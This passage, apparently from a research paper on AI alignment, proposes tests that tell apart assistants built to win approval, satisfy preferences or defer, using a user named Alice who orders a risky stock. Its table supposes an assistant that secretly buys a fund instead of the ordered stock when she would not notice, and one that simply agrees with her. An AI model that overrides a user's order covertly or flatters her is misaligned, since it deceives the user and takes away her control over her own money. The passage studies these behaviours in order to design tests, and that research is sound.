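An assistant that wants approval, one that satisfies preferences and one that defers will often give the same reply. To tell them apart, a test has to include situations in which they would act differently. Alice's savings provide three:

| What the assistant is built to do | She leans towards the stock and asks for its view | She has heard the risks and orders the stock | She gives the same order but would never discover a switch to the fund |
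|---|---|---|---|
| Win her approval | Agrees with her | Buys the stock | Has no reason to prefer either |
| Satisfy her preferences over time | Says whatever leads to the best result | Buys the stock only if refusing would cost her more than the regret | Buys the fund if she would be better off with it |
| Defer to her choice | Can disagree openly | Buys the stock | Buys the stock |

Pradhan and colleagues tested something like the first situation, where agreement is poor evidence of respect. The third situation is more informative because the assistant can't be obeying merely to avoid her resentment. AlShikh's tasks come closest to the third, but they involved business documents that affected other people, and the user could have found the changes by reading the draft.

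A tester would also need to vary how much Alice stands to lose. If the assistant buys the stock when the expected loss is small but switches to the fund when it is large, it is weighing her order against the loss. If it buys the stock at every level of loss, it may treat her order as decisive, or it may only give the order more weight than the largest loss tested. A case in which the purchase would harm someone else would help rule out the possibility that the assistant carries out any order.
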